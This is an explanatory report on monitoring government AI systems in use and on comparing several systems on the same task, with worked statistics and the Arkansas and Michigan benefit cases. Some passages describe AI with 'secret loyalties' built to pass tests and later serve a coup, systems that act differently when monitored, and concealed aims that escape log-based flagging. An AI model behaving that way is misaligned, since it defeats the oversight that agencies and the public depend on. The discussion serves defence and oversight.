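# Monitoring government AI systems in use, and running several systems on the same task

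## What is being recommended, and why for government

Government offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide benefit claims, check identities, select cases for inspection and answer questions from the public. These systems make mistakes, and an office that tested its system before launch may still miss mistakes that arise later. Two safeguards are common in advice to governments. The first is continuous monitoring, which means regularly measuring a system's inputs, outputs and effects while it is in use, with a planned response when a measure falls outside its acceptable range. The second is giving the same task to more than one system, so that staff can compare the answers and find cases where at least one system is wrong.

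### An office with 5,000 errors a month

Suppose an office uses one AI system to help decide 100,000 benefit claims a month. The system's error rate is the share of claims for which its answer differs from the decision a careful and lawful examination would reach. If the error rate is 5% and staff follow the system, the office makes 5,000 wrong decisions a month, or 60,000 a year.

The office has 100,000 answers in the same format and does not know which 5,000 are wrong. It has no list of right answers to check them against, because with such a list it would not need the system.

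A system that flags ineligible claims can make two kinds of error. In a false positive, it flags an eligible person's claim, and that person goes without money. In a false negative, it fails to flag an ineligible person's claim, and that person gets paid. The office is more likely to hear about false positives, since a person who is refused may appeal, while someone paid by mistake has little reason to report it. An overall error rate of 5% does not show how many errors are of each kind.

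The figure may also not stay at 5%. If a large employer closes and a new kind of applicant appears, or the legislature changes the rule on savings, the system's answers can get worse even though nobody has changed the software. This is called drift, which means a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in how its outputs relate to the right answers. Drift is a major reason to measure a system after launch as well as before.

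### Three arrangements that people confuse

An office can have more than one AI system for different reasons, and only one of the usual arrangements reveals errors in individual cases.

Supplier diversity means buying AI from several providers, whether or not their systems work on the same cases. The benefits office might buy its claims system from one company and its telephone assistant from another. It can then bargain harder, and it loses less if one company fails or falls out of favour. According to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to drop the AI developer Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Agencies had listed Anthropic's Claude 25 times in their reports for 2025. An agency with a second supplier under contract can cope with an order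 like that. But each claim in the benefits office still goes through only one system, so all 5,000 errors still reach claimants.

A backup is a second system that stays idle until the main one stops. It is a form of redundancy, which means having more than one system able to do the same task, and it keeps claims moving during an outage. But because it processes nothing while the main system is running, it provides no check on that system's answers. If the main system keeps running but gives wrong answers, the backup does not take over.

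Parallel running means giving the same case to two or more systems and comparing their answers. The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which the systems do not all give the same answer. If one system answers "pay" on a claim and the other answers "refuse", one of them must be wrong, and a caseworker knows which file to review. The caseworker's decision on that file is called adjudication. Of the three arrangements, only parallel running identifies individual cases containing errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

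Comparing two systems' answers misses the cases where both are wrong in the same way, because the answers match and no one opens the file. Later sections measure this gap. Its size depends on the error correlation, which is how much more often two systems are wrong on the same cases than chance would produce, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. An office that bought two identical copies of one model would pay twice and learn almost nothing from comparing their answers.

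### From vacuum tubes to public administration

Running several systems on the same task is an older idea than the present kind of AI. The mathematician John von Neumann had to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. His solution was to feed the same information to several identical machines at once and accept "the result that comes out of a majority of these machines" (quoted in *The power of aircraft hydraulic redundancy systems*, an article from STLE, a society of lubrication engineers). This is parallel running with a vote in place of the caseworker. Identical machines worked well enough for von Neumann because tubes fail more or less at random, which copies of an AI model do not.

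In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government in "Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap". He argued against an ideal he found among administrators, an organisation with one unit for each task, nothing to spare, and every part "wholly compatible, precisely connected, fully determined, and, therefore, perfectly reliable". Acquisition Talk, a blog about military procurement, quotes the phrase in its post *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* Landau's first objection was that no part is perfectly reliable. Von Neumann had proved that a whole can be more reliable than any of its parts if it has enough spare ones, and Landau added that the number of spares needed may be acceptable, because reliability grows much faster than the number of spares.

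Landau's second objection matters more for AI, because it concerns what an organisation can know. He wrote that a plan put into effect is an experiment, and that without controls nobody can tell which course of action is best. An agency should therefore follow several competing strategies at once and keep them separate. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* quotes his conclusion that in an organisation cut down to the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected".

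Acquisition Talk uses rocket launches as its example. The Pentagon was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and according to the blog, nobody could have known this was too much until SpaceX built a reusable rocket that reached low orbit for under $100 million.

Landau's claim is too strong if taken literally, because some errors come to light without any duplicate, as when a bridge sags or a payment bounces. But if the benefits office asks an experienced caseworker to decide a few hundred claims afresh and compares the results with the system's, that caseworker is a second part doing the same task, which is what Landau said the office needed. His argument is strongest where nothing that happens later reveals an error. Benefit decisions come close to this, because a wrongly refused claim looks exactly like a rightly refused one in the files. On this view, the two modern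 recommendations are more alike than they seem. Measuring an error rate requires someone to work out the right answer a second time for a sample of cases, while parallel running has a machine do a second assessment of every case.

Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, called efficiency the most pernicious doctrine ever imposed on public administration, because a lean organisation becomes "error-intolerant" and the failure of a single part can endanger the whole. One of their examples is the car maker Chrysler, which eliminated its parts inventory to save money and then had a strike that left 21,000 workers idle at plants that were not on strike. They recommended that independent experts first search a plan for faults that could make it fail, and that managers add redundancy only there, as aircraft designers did in giving the Boeing 747 three inertial navigation systems.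 They also accepted that spending on reliability has an optimum, beyond which further spending is not worthwhile. The idea of combining a search for faults with duplicates of vital parts therefore dates back at least to the 1980s, although their search aims to find faults before they cause harm, while monitoring mostly finds them in operation.

Officials usually try to avoid duplicated work. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication*, a US Government Accountability Office guide for auditors and policymakers, helps readers find duplication, which it defines as more than one agency or program doing the same work for the same people. Two AI systems that process the same claims in one office are not two programs, but a manager who asks for money for the second should expect to be asked whether it is duplication. Scholars of organisations have raised stronger objections to running several systems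 than the expense, and those belong in the discussion of costs.

### Two proposals from 2025, with two dangers in mind

Proposals to buy or run several AI systems in government are recent. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) worries about a "cognitive monoculture". A handful of companies build the leading models, with similar architectures and overlapping training data from the internet, so a flaw in one model may well be present in the others. The post recommends "ensemble governance", in which officials would base critical analyses or decisions on the combined outputs of several diverse models, checking one against another, with a human in the loop. For the most critical systems, it also recommends continuous and independent verification.

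The post's examples support comparing several models in some cases but not others. Two are failures at single companies in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively agreeable and xAI's Grok began to insert remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers. Comparison would help there, since the other companies' models were not doing the same thing. The post closes with an imagined crisis in which the AI systems of several governments all mistake minor military drills for preparations for war, because their developers tuned them on much the same diplomatic texts. Comparing those models would not have exposed the error, since they all made it. Another precedent prue cites is the Pentagon's rule from the 1960s to the 1980s that at least two plants must be able to make each critical electronic component. That rule protected supply, but two plants working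 from one design will both reproduce a flaw in it. The value of running several models therefore depends on how different they are, and the post has no measurements of that.

Two months earlier, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, had given governments similar-sounding advice for another reason. The report is about the risk that a very small group could seize power with the help of AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. One route is through what it calls secret loyalties. For example, the head of an AI company could have its systems built to pass every test and then serve him during a coup. If a government buys everything from one provider, it could be in serious trouble if that provider is subverted. Forethought therefore advises governments to procure AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The AI itself must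 also come from several developers, because buying military robots from several makers gives no protection if they all build on the same developer's AI.

This is supplier diversity, meant to prevent any single provider from controlling enough systems to carry out a coup. Any protection it provides doesn't depend on comparing different systems' answers to the same question. Forethought comes closer to parallel running when it remarks that developers of similar ability could deploy systems to monitor each other in high-stakes settings. Even so, a benefits office could follow the procurement advice fully and still find none of its 5,000 errors. Comparing answers would do little against a secret loyalty, because a system built to behave normally until a chosen day would give answers that match the others' until then.

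### What is different about a government office

Private firms also make mistakes with AI, but a few features of public administration make the same error rate more serious and harder to notice in government.

One reason is that an AI system repeats its mistakes. Suppose 50 caseworkers share the 100,000 claims, 2,000 each. A caseworker who misunderstands the rule on part-time earnings will get some of those 2,000 wrong. If one AI system handles all the claims and has the same fault, the error affects every part-time earner among the 100,000, and does so again the next month. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) lists inconsistent decisions by low-level officials among the problems that AI could in theory cure. Perhaps it can, but a system that treats like cases alike will also repeat a wrong answer across them. This repetition does help with monitoring, because one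 fault repeated a thousand times is easier to spot than a thousand unrelated mistakes.

Another reason is that the people affected cannot go elsewhere. A bank that turns down good borrowers loses them to other banks, and the loss eventually shows in its accounts. Someone wrongly refused benefits has no other benefits office to try. The office learns of its mistake only through complaints and appeals, which come from people with the time, knowledge or help to make them.

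A public decision must also be lawful and rest on reasons. Bell argues that the opacity of AI, together with the nonintuitive correlations it relies on, threatens the principle that the state judges persons individually. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that an administrator can trace the logic of an ordinary database query step by step when it gives an odd result, but when an AI system's output suggests denying someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even to reproduce. Parallel running does not solve this, because two systems that both return "refuse" still give no reason that a claimant could contest. The refusal may even be the right answer and still be unlawful because it lacks reasons, and neither the error rate nor the disagreement rate will reflect this.

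The traditional safeguard, a person who checks each output, is under strain. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department described the practice that way in October. Staff shortages are a reason to use methods that direct the remaining people to the doubtful cases, but they also make those methods harder to use, because someone has to adjudicate those cases.

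### How many uses there are

The fullest public count of government AI uses in the United States is the yearly inventory of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. GovExec reported in April 2026 that the 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI in federal agencies. Agencies classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact, which means that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. Some of the other uses go beyond back-office work. Brookings found that 17 uses at the Social Security Administration, about half of the agency's list, support service delivery and benefits processing.

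Not all of the 3,611 reported uses are in daily operation. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the total includes planned systems and pilots, and agencies had already retired about 9% of the entries. The total also omits some uses. The inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allowed agencies to certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products without listing each one, unless the use was high-impact.

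Sources disagree on the growth rate. GovExec reports a 105% increase, from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings reports 69%, which implies a 2024 total of a little over 2,100. Part of the rise comes from changes in reporting. NASA's count went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was due to fuller reporting, with no major change in actual use. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses.

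The high-impact group matters most for the two safeguards, and its boundary is not firm. Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact but decided on examination that they were not, often because they judged that the AI was not the principal basis for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this test is "extremely narrow". A system that ranks claims for a caseworker, who then signs the refusals, might well not count as high-impact. Brookings also found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information on safeguards, which include testing before launch, impact assessments, appeals and monitoring.

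## The steps of continuous monitoring

In continuous monitoring, an office repeats the same steps for as long as a system is in use. Staff keep a list of their systems, record which version of each is running, log inputs and outputs, compare the figures with a baseline, and act when a figure passes a limit. There is no agreed standard for this yet. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI in use, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combined participants' comments with a review of 87 papers and concluded that best practices and tested methods were only beginning to appear. Participants were often unsure what to measure, and one said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

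### Lists, versions and logs

The list comes first because nobody can measure a system they don't know about. A yearly inventory is too slow for continuous monitoring. For each system, the list should give the decisions it affects, the supplier, and the name of the person who can switch it off. Even a careful list will be incomplete, since staff may ask an AI service work questions on their own phones, a problem that participants in the NIST workshops raised.

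The second step is to record versions. A supplier can replace the model without changing the product's name, so the benefits office may be running different software even if it has changed nothing itself. The record should cover the model's version, the written instructions the office gives it, the data sources it uses, and the date of every change to these. A contract can require the supplier to keep a version fixed and to give notice before changing it.

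If the supplier doesn't disclose the version number, the office can keep a set of 200 old claims and run them through the system every week. If the system normally changes its answer on three of them and this week changes it on 19, something has changed. The office has to learn the normal figure first, because many AI systems can give different answers to the same input.

For every claim, the log should record the version of the system in use, the information the system received, its answer, the caseworker's final decision, and any later complaint or appeal. These records are often kept in separate computer systems, so they need a shared claim number. The log should also have a separate field for overrides, which are cases in which a caseworker rejects the system's answer. A fall in overrides may mean that the system has improved, or that tired caseworkers have stopped checking its answers.

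It is hard to know in advance what a log will need to contain. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, a study of two checklists for government purchases of AI, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) ask what an agency should record now so that it can later investigate unfair treatment of a group nobody had thought to check. If the benefits log does not record who works part-time, the office cannot find out later whether part-time workers fared worse. But a log that detailed also holds people's incomes and illnesses, and Rao and colleagues list privacy risks among the barriers to monitoring. The office has to decide who may read the log and how long to keep it.

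### Baselines and indicators

A baseline is the value an indicator should have when nothing is wrong. It can come from tests before launch, the system's first weeks in use, or the decisions staff made before the system arrived. The first weeks are the easiest source but also the riskiest, because any fault present at launch becomes part of the baseline.

These are indicators that the benefits office could use:

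| Indicator | Baseline | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims approved | Earlier weeks | New kinds of claimant, a new version or a new fault |
| Mix of claimants | Claims in the launch tests | The system is receiving cases unlike those in its tests |
| Share of answers that caseworkers override | Earlier weeks | Worse answers if it rises, better answers or less checking if it falls |
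| Share of appeals that claimants win | Earlier months | More wrong refusals, some of them months old |
| Share of existing claimants who lose money at a review | Reviews by staff before the system | A stricter method or a fault |
| Errors in a sample that caseworkers decide afresh | The same exercise at launch | Less accurate answers |

Shen and colleagues say that monitoring is relatively easy to set up once an office has chosen an indicator. Choosing one is harder, because every method of detecting anomalies requires someone to first specify what counts as an anomaly. Participants in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to measure whatever is already in the data, such as processing time, and that an indicator becomes less reliable once managers use it as a target. For example, caseworkers who know that their manager wants fewer overrides can override the system less often even if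 it hasn't improved.

### Two kinds of drift and a test for each

When a large employer closes, it causes input drift, because the mix of claimants changes. A new rule on savings causes concept drift, because it changes the right answer to some claims even if they look the same as before. An office can detect input drift from its incoming claims alone, but to detect concept drift, someone has to work out the right answers.

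A chi-squared test is one way to check for input drift. Suppose that at launch 50% of claimants had lost a full-time job, 30% worked part-time and 20% were in other situations. Out of 2,000 claims, the office would expect 1,000, 600 and 400 from these groups. This week it receives 920, 680 and 400. For each group, an analyst squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the expected number, which gives 6.4, 10.7 and 0. The total is 17.1. If the underlying mix had not changed, a total that large would occur about once in 5,000 weeks, so the mix has almost certainly changed.

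The answers may still be as good as before, since the system may handle part-time earners as well as anyone else. Shen and colleagues treat telling relevant shifts from irrelevant ones as an open research problem. The problem is harder with large numbers of claims. Over 100,000 claims, a move of a single percentage point from the first group to the second gives a total of 53, which is far beyond chance but may have no practical importance. The office should therefore also set a minimum size of shift to investigate.

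The office can check for concept drift by comparing two samples of claims that caseworkers have decided afresh. Suppose they found the system wrong on 25 of 500 claims at launch and on 45 of 500 six months later, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 9%. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is about 1.6 percentage points, so the rise is about 2.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about once in 75 comparisons. The samples must contain similar claims, because a larger share of difficult cases would raise the error rate even if the rules had stayed the same.

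This second test takes staff time, and it can come late. Research cited by Rao and colleagues found that correct answers for systems in use are often delayed, costly or unavailable. Most offices will want a measure that takes less staff time to check between samples.

### A control chart for approvals

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation. The chart has a line at the baseline and a limit on either side, and staff add a point each week.

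Suppose one branch of the benefits office makes 2,000 decisions a week and normally approves 70% of claims. The weekly approval rate will vary a little even if nothing else changes, because different people apply. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation and equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the approval rate and n is the number of decisions. Here it is √(0.7 × 0.3/2,000), or about 1.02 percentage points. The usual limits are three standard errors above and below the normal rate, here about 66.9% and 73.1%. Only a week with fewer than 1,339 or more than 1,461 approvals needs action.

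With limits this wide, a single chart should give a false alarm only about once in seven years. But an office with 20 such charts can expect about three false alarms a year, and an office with 200 can expect one every two weeks. Shen and colleagues warn that engineers who monitor many measures at once may get more false alarms than they can handle and still miss real problems.

The chart reveals large changes quickly but small ones slowly. If a faulty update cuts the approval rate to 65%, there is a 96% chance of an alarm in the first week. If the rate falls to 68%, the chance is only about 15% a week, and the alarm takes between six and seven weeks on average. By then the branch has refused about 260 more people than it otherwise would have. A common extra rule is to investigate after eight weeks in a row below the baseline. If the office uses this rule alongside the limits, the average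 wait for an alarm after a one-point fall drops from about 44 weeks to about 16.

A chart that combines all the branches is more sensitive, with limits only 0.9 percentage points from the baseline at 23,000 decisions a week. The formula for these limits allows only for chance, and holidays and seasonal work may move the approval rate by more than that, so the office would have to widen the limits to fit the variation in its own past weeks. An overall chart can also hide a fault that affects a small group, or two faults that cancel out. If the system begins to refuse 50 eligible people a week and to approve 50 ineligible ones, the approval rate does not change.

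The chart's most serious weakness is that it detects only change. Suppose 74% of claimants are eligible, but from its first day the system approves only 70%, all of them eligible. Every week 80 people wrongly go without money. The office takes its baseline from the first few weeks, sets its limits around 70%, and sees a steady line well inside them for years. The office needs a baseline from outside the system to find this error.

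### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas's ARChoices program pays for carers to help elderly and disabled people at home, so that they can stay out of nursing homes. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person received. The state began to set the hours with an algorithm in January 2016, according to a chronology by the Arkansas Department of Human Services. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by the lawyers who sued the state, a nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but the algorithm then sorted the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

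This was simple technology by today's standards. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call such systems "hand-coded" because people write the rules rather than having the system learn them from data. They add that even written rules can be too numerous and entangled for anyone to follow. The Arkansas algorithm ran to 16 pages. The head of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand it and knew of nobody at the agency who could explain it.

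Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, had her care cut from 46 hours a week to 35, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that, according to the lawsuit brought on her behalf, her condition had not improved and her answers showed the same or greater needs. In May 2016 the state reviewed the program and found that 47% of participants, about 4,000 people, had lost hours.

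At least two things were wrong. The company that put the algorithm into software had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people, according to The Markup (2020). The state had also lost the data it used to set each group's hours, as it admitted in court documents, so nobody could check whether those hours were enough. The software faults probably explain only part of the 4,000 cuts, and many of the others may have resulted from the rules working as the state intended.

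The lawsuits exposed the faults. During the federal trial in October 2016, the designer of the method worked out one client's result and got a different answer than the state's software had given, which amounted to an accidental parallel run on a single case. Working a few test cases by hand before launch could have revealed the same discrepancy ten months earlier.

The courts ruled against the state because it had given inadequate notice, and they never ruled that the algorithm miscalculated. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the federal district court found for Jacobs because the state had not given her adequate notice, but it rejected her claim that the program lacked ascertainable standards. Seven other participants sued in state court in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human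 Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 the state court barred the algorithm for everyone until the state adopted it properly, because the public notice of the rule had not described how significant the change was.

A control chart that began in January 2016 would probably have shown no change, since the algorithm worked much the same way in June as in January. The useful indicator was the share of people who lost hours compared with their last assessment by a nurse. If the state reassessed its 8,000 or so participants once a year, it handled about 150 a week. Nobody has published how often nurses used to reduce hours, so this example assumes 30%, a deliberately high guess. The upper limit for 150 cases would then be about 41%. With a true rate of 47%, the weekly share would exceed that limit in roughly nine weeks out of ten, so the state could have had an alarm in January.

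An alarm of that kind gives the agency a reason to review case files, though it does not prove an error. A new method is supposed to change some results, and the nurses might have been too generous. The review can start with people who lost hours although their condition was the same. The natural next step would have been to sort the cuts by diagnosis, which might well have drawn attention to diabetes and cerebral palsy.

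The state told the court that it did not regularly count the people who lost hours. But it had the 47% figure by May 2016, and the algorithm stayed in use for most participants until the ruling two years later. The agency had a measurement, but no limit that would trigger an alarm and no planned response.

### Pausing, reverting and deciding cases again

Some NIST participants called for "deviation thresholds", limits that trigger a review or a correction. An office can set two, with a named person reading 50 files within two days if the first is crossed. If the second is crossed, the system stops deciding the affected claims until someone has found the cause. If the problem affects only part-time earners' claims, caseworkers can take over those while the system continues with the rest, which matters in an office that lacks the staff to decide 100,000 claims a month by hand.

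Going back to an earlier version is quicker, if the supplier still offers it and it complies with current law. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that after the 2018 ruling, a federal Medicaid official wrote that Arkansas could not return to its old method, which relied on nurses' discretion, because the federal government had approved the program based on the new kind of assessment. An office should therefore decide before launch what would replace the system, and confirm that the substitute is lawful.

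Neither measure helps the people whose cases the system has already decided. If a faulty version ran for six weeks in the branch with 2,000 decisions a week, and 30% of those decisions were refusals, the branch would have 3,600 refusals to review. If the fault affected only part-time earners, and they made up 30% of those refusals, staff could use a good log to narrow the review to about 1,080 cases. Wrong approvals need a separate search, and the office will have to decide whether to ask for any money back.

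The office should reopen these cases itself instead of waiting for appeals. In Arkansas, people who appealed within ten days kept their hours until the hearing, but if they lost, they owed the state for the care they had received. Some 4,000 people had lost hours, but only around 100 came to Legal Aid over about a year. Others may have appealed without its help, but the number of complaints is still a poor guide to how many people an error has affected. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, credits press coverage with forcing the state to fix errors in the algorithm.

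### Agents that take many actions

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, so it has more chances to go wrong than the systems described so far, which return one answer per case. An agent in the benefits office might read a claimant's letter, look up earnings in a tax database, correct the record, stop a payment and send a notice. If tasks take 20 steps and each step has an independent 1% chance of error, about 18% of tasks will contain at least one error.

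The office needs a record of each step the agent took, with the time, the information it used, the action and what that action changed, because a log of the final result will not show where the error began. Running the task again is a poor substitute for this record, because an agent may take different steps the second time. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, recommend that governments support activity logs for agents and identifiers that show which developer is accountable for an agent's actions.

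Such records are expensive for long tasks. Rao and colleagues note that when many agents run on different machines, communication delays make it impossible to record all their states at once. They also cite concerns that an AI system might behave differently when it can detect monitoring. The surrounding software should therefore write the log, so that the office does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did.

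A weekly chart is also too slow for monitoring agents. An agent that misapplies a rule on Monday could stop thousands of payments before anyone plots Friday's figures. Staff need ways to intervene while the agent is running, such as an hourly cap on how many payments it may stop, a requirement that a person approve any action that is hard to undo, and a stop command that the agent cannot override. Agents may work too fast for people to follow every step, so the cap has to take effect automatically, with a person deciding whether to restart the agent. Stopping an agent halfway can create a new problem if, for example, it has cancelled a payment but not yet sent the notice that explains how to appeal. The log of the agent's steps shows staff what they have to finish or reverse.

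### Records for overseers outside the agency

These steps assume that the agency wants to find its own mistakes. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) instead addresses the risk that officials will use AI to abuse their power, mainly in the armed forces, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement. Human officials can refuse or delay an unlawful order, but that check weakens as AI replaces them. The companies that supply the AI are poorly placed to notice abuse, because government contracts often forbid them to retain any data.

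Forethought proposes that the law require comprehensive logs of government AI use and make those logs federal records. It also proposes software that would automatically flag suspicious AI behavior to an oversight body outside the agency, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance. Forethought argues that AI is in principle much easier to audit than people, because it reasons in text and leaves records that other AI systems can search.

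The logging proposal is the stronger of the two because every later investigation needs records to examine. Logging would also help with ordinary errors. Federal agencies may discard records only under set rules, and a similar state rule would have given Arkansas a reason to keep the data it used to set care hours.

Automatic flagging, like running 200 control charts, can produce too many false alarms. If the government logged a million AI exchanges a day and the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, the committee would receive 1,000 false alarms daily. Forethought does not say how the software would decide what is suspicious, and a system that conceals its aims might leave nothing unusual in its written reasoning. Flagging also would not have helped people like Ethel Jacobs, because the Arkansas algorithm applied the same faulty rules to everyone from the start and did nothing that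 looked suspicious.

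## Measuring the error rate when the right answers are unknown

A control chart can show that a system's answers have changed, but to find out how many are wrong, an office needs right answers to compare them with. Few of these become available unless the office looks for them. If it wrongly pays a claim, an employer's wage report may show months later that the claimant was working, but if it wrongly refuses one, there is no payment to check and often no further record, so it may never learn the right answer. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome is visible only for cases that were decided one way. Some refused claimants appeal, but they are not typical of those who don't.

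An office can still get right answers by having people decide a random sample of claims again, planting test cases whose answers it already knows, counting the appeals that claimants win, or waiting for later events to show whether a decision was right. Only the random sample gives an estimate of the error rate across all claims.

### Deciding 400 claims again

Suppose the benefits office picks 400 of the month's 100,000 claims at random, and experienced caseworkers decide each one from scratch. They should not see the system's answer, because someone who has just read "refuse" may look for reasons to refuse. If their decisions show that the system was wrong on 20 of the 400 claims, its estimated error rate is 5%.

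Another 400 claims would give a slightly different figure. The usual margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the error rate in the sample and n is the sample size. Here the margin is 2.1 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 2.9% and 7.1%, or between 2,900 and 7,100 wrong decisions a month. Ranges calculated this way contain the true rate about 19 times out of 20. Halving the margin takes four times as many claims. The total number of claims hardly affects the margin, so an office with ten million claims a month would get the same margin from a sample of 400.

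A smaller sample is enough to notice a large change. Suppose the office knows from long experience that the rate is 5% and wants to know if it doubles. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing the change. The number of files it needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

where p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The answer is about 150 files. The office would investigate if 12 or more of them contained an error, since it would expect seven or eight at the old rate and 15 at the new one. Errors come in whole numbers, so the exact figures differ a little from the targets, with a false alarm 7% of the time and an 83% chance of noticing the change.

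Detecting a small change requires a far larger sample. A rise from 5% to 6% means 1,000 more wrong decisions a month, and by the same formula, a sample of about 3,100 files is needed to detect it.

A sample with no errors doesn't prove that the system makes none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 300 clean files, the office can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but that still allows for almost 1,000 wrong decisions a month.

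### Small groups and refused claims

A group that makes up 2% of claimants will supply only about eight of the 400 files. If the system is wrong on 20% of this group's claims, four times the overall rate, then in about one month in six none of the eight files will contain an error. The office has to sample such a group separately, for example by drawing another 400 files from the group's 2,000 claims.

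It then has to weight each group's result by that group's share of the population. If the rate is 20% in the small group and 4.7% among everyone else, the overall rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 4.7%, or about 5%. Pooling the two samples of 400 without weighting them would give about 12%.

Refusals also need their own sample, since they are usually the minority of decisions and a wrong refusal does a different kind of harm from a wrong payment. Unemployment insurance in the United States already samples them separately. Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), every state draws random samples each week, and independent state investigators examine them. Over a year, a state must select 480 paid claims, or 360 in the ten smallest states, and 150 of each of three types of denial: those based on past earnings, on how the job ended, and on other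 grounds, such as not looking for work.

The practice goes back to a study of six cities in 1979 and 1980. Investigators thoroughly examined a small sample of payments and found error rates well above those previously reported, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook No. 395, 5th Edition*.

The denial samples show how often wrong refusals occur in a program that still relies heavily on staff. *Workers Denied*, a brief from the National Employment Law Project (O'Rourke, 2025), reports that between 9% and 19% of denials over the previous ten years were improper. In 2023, 11.3% of earnings-related denials were improper nationally, compared with 25.6% in California and 34.8% in Georgia. Georgia's figure is based on 146 cases and has a margin of error of about eight points, so it is clearly above the national rate. Dividing the sample further soon produces useless figures. For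 example, Georgia's results give a rate of 33.6% for a subgroup with two cases in the sample.

An office also has to decide what to count as an error. California's total error rate for earnings-related denials was 97.5%, yet only about a quarter of the denials were improper. In most of the others, the state had skipped a required check of more recent earnings, but the person was ineligible anyway. Similarly, insufficient documentation accounted for more than 77% of improper payments in Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, in fiscal 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*. The benefits office should record procedural faults, since they can make a decision unlawful, but report them separately from wrong outcomes.

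### Reviews before payment at Social Security

The US Social Security Administration (SSA) pays disability benefits, and state agencies make the initial decisions. The SSA's *Types of Federal Quality Reviews* (2025) describes continuing reviews that measure how accurate these decisions are and check whether each state performs acceptably. Software selects the sample cases as soon as staff enter a decision, and the SSA reviews them before the decisions take effect. Its reviewers consider all the available evidence and apply the same rules as the original staff.

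The timing means a mistake in a sampled case can be corrected before it harms the claimant. But the reviewers are checking an existing decision, so they may be inclined to agree with it. And if the rules they share with the original staff misstate the law, both will get the same wrong answer.

*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes another of the agency's projects, a model that estimated which pending disability cases would end in an award of benefits, so that staff could take those first. The model predicted awards in 10% of cases, when the usual share was 2.5% to 3%. The agency did not show the predictions to the people deciding the cases, so their decisions served as an independent check on the model. If they had seen the predictions, they might have granted more of the claims predicted to succeed, and the model would have looked more accurate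 than it was.

Social Security also has software called Insight, which checks the text of decisions for about 30 kinds of flaw. For example, it can flag a decision that cites a rule for the wrong age group. This finds some errors without anyone deciding the case again, but a decision with none of these flaws can still be wrong. Insight is associated with better work in the agency's internal studies, though Glaze and colleagues note that formal evaluations have been limited.

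### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to detect fraud by people claiming unemployment benefits and to impose penalties, in many cases without any human involvement.

The state reviewed a first batch of 22,427 findings in 2016 and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). That is the source of the 93% error rate for which MiDAS is known. The full review came later. In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the agency reported on all 62,784 findings that people had not appealed:

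| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

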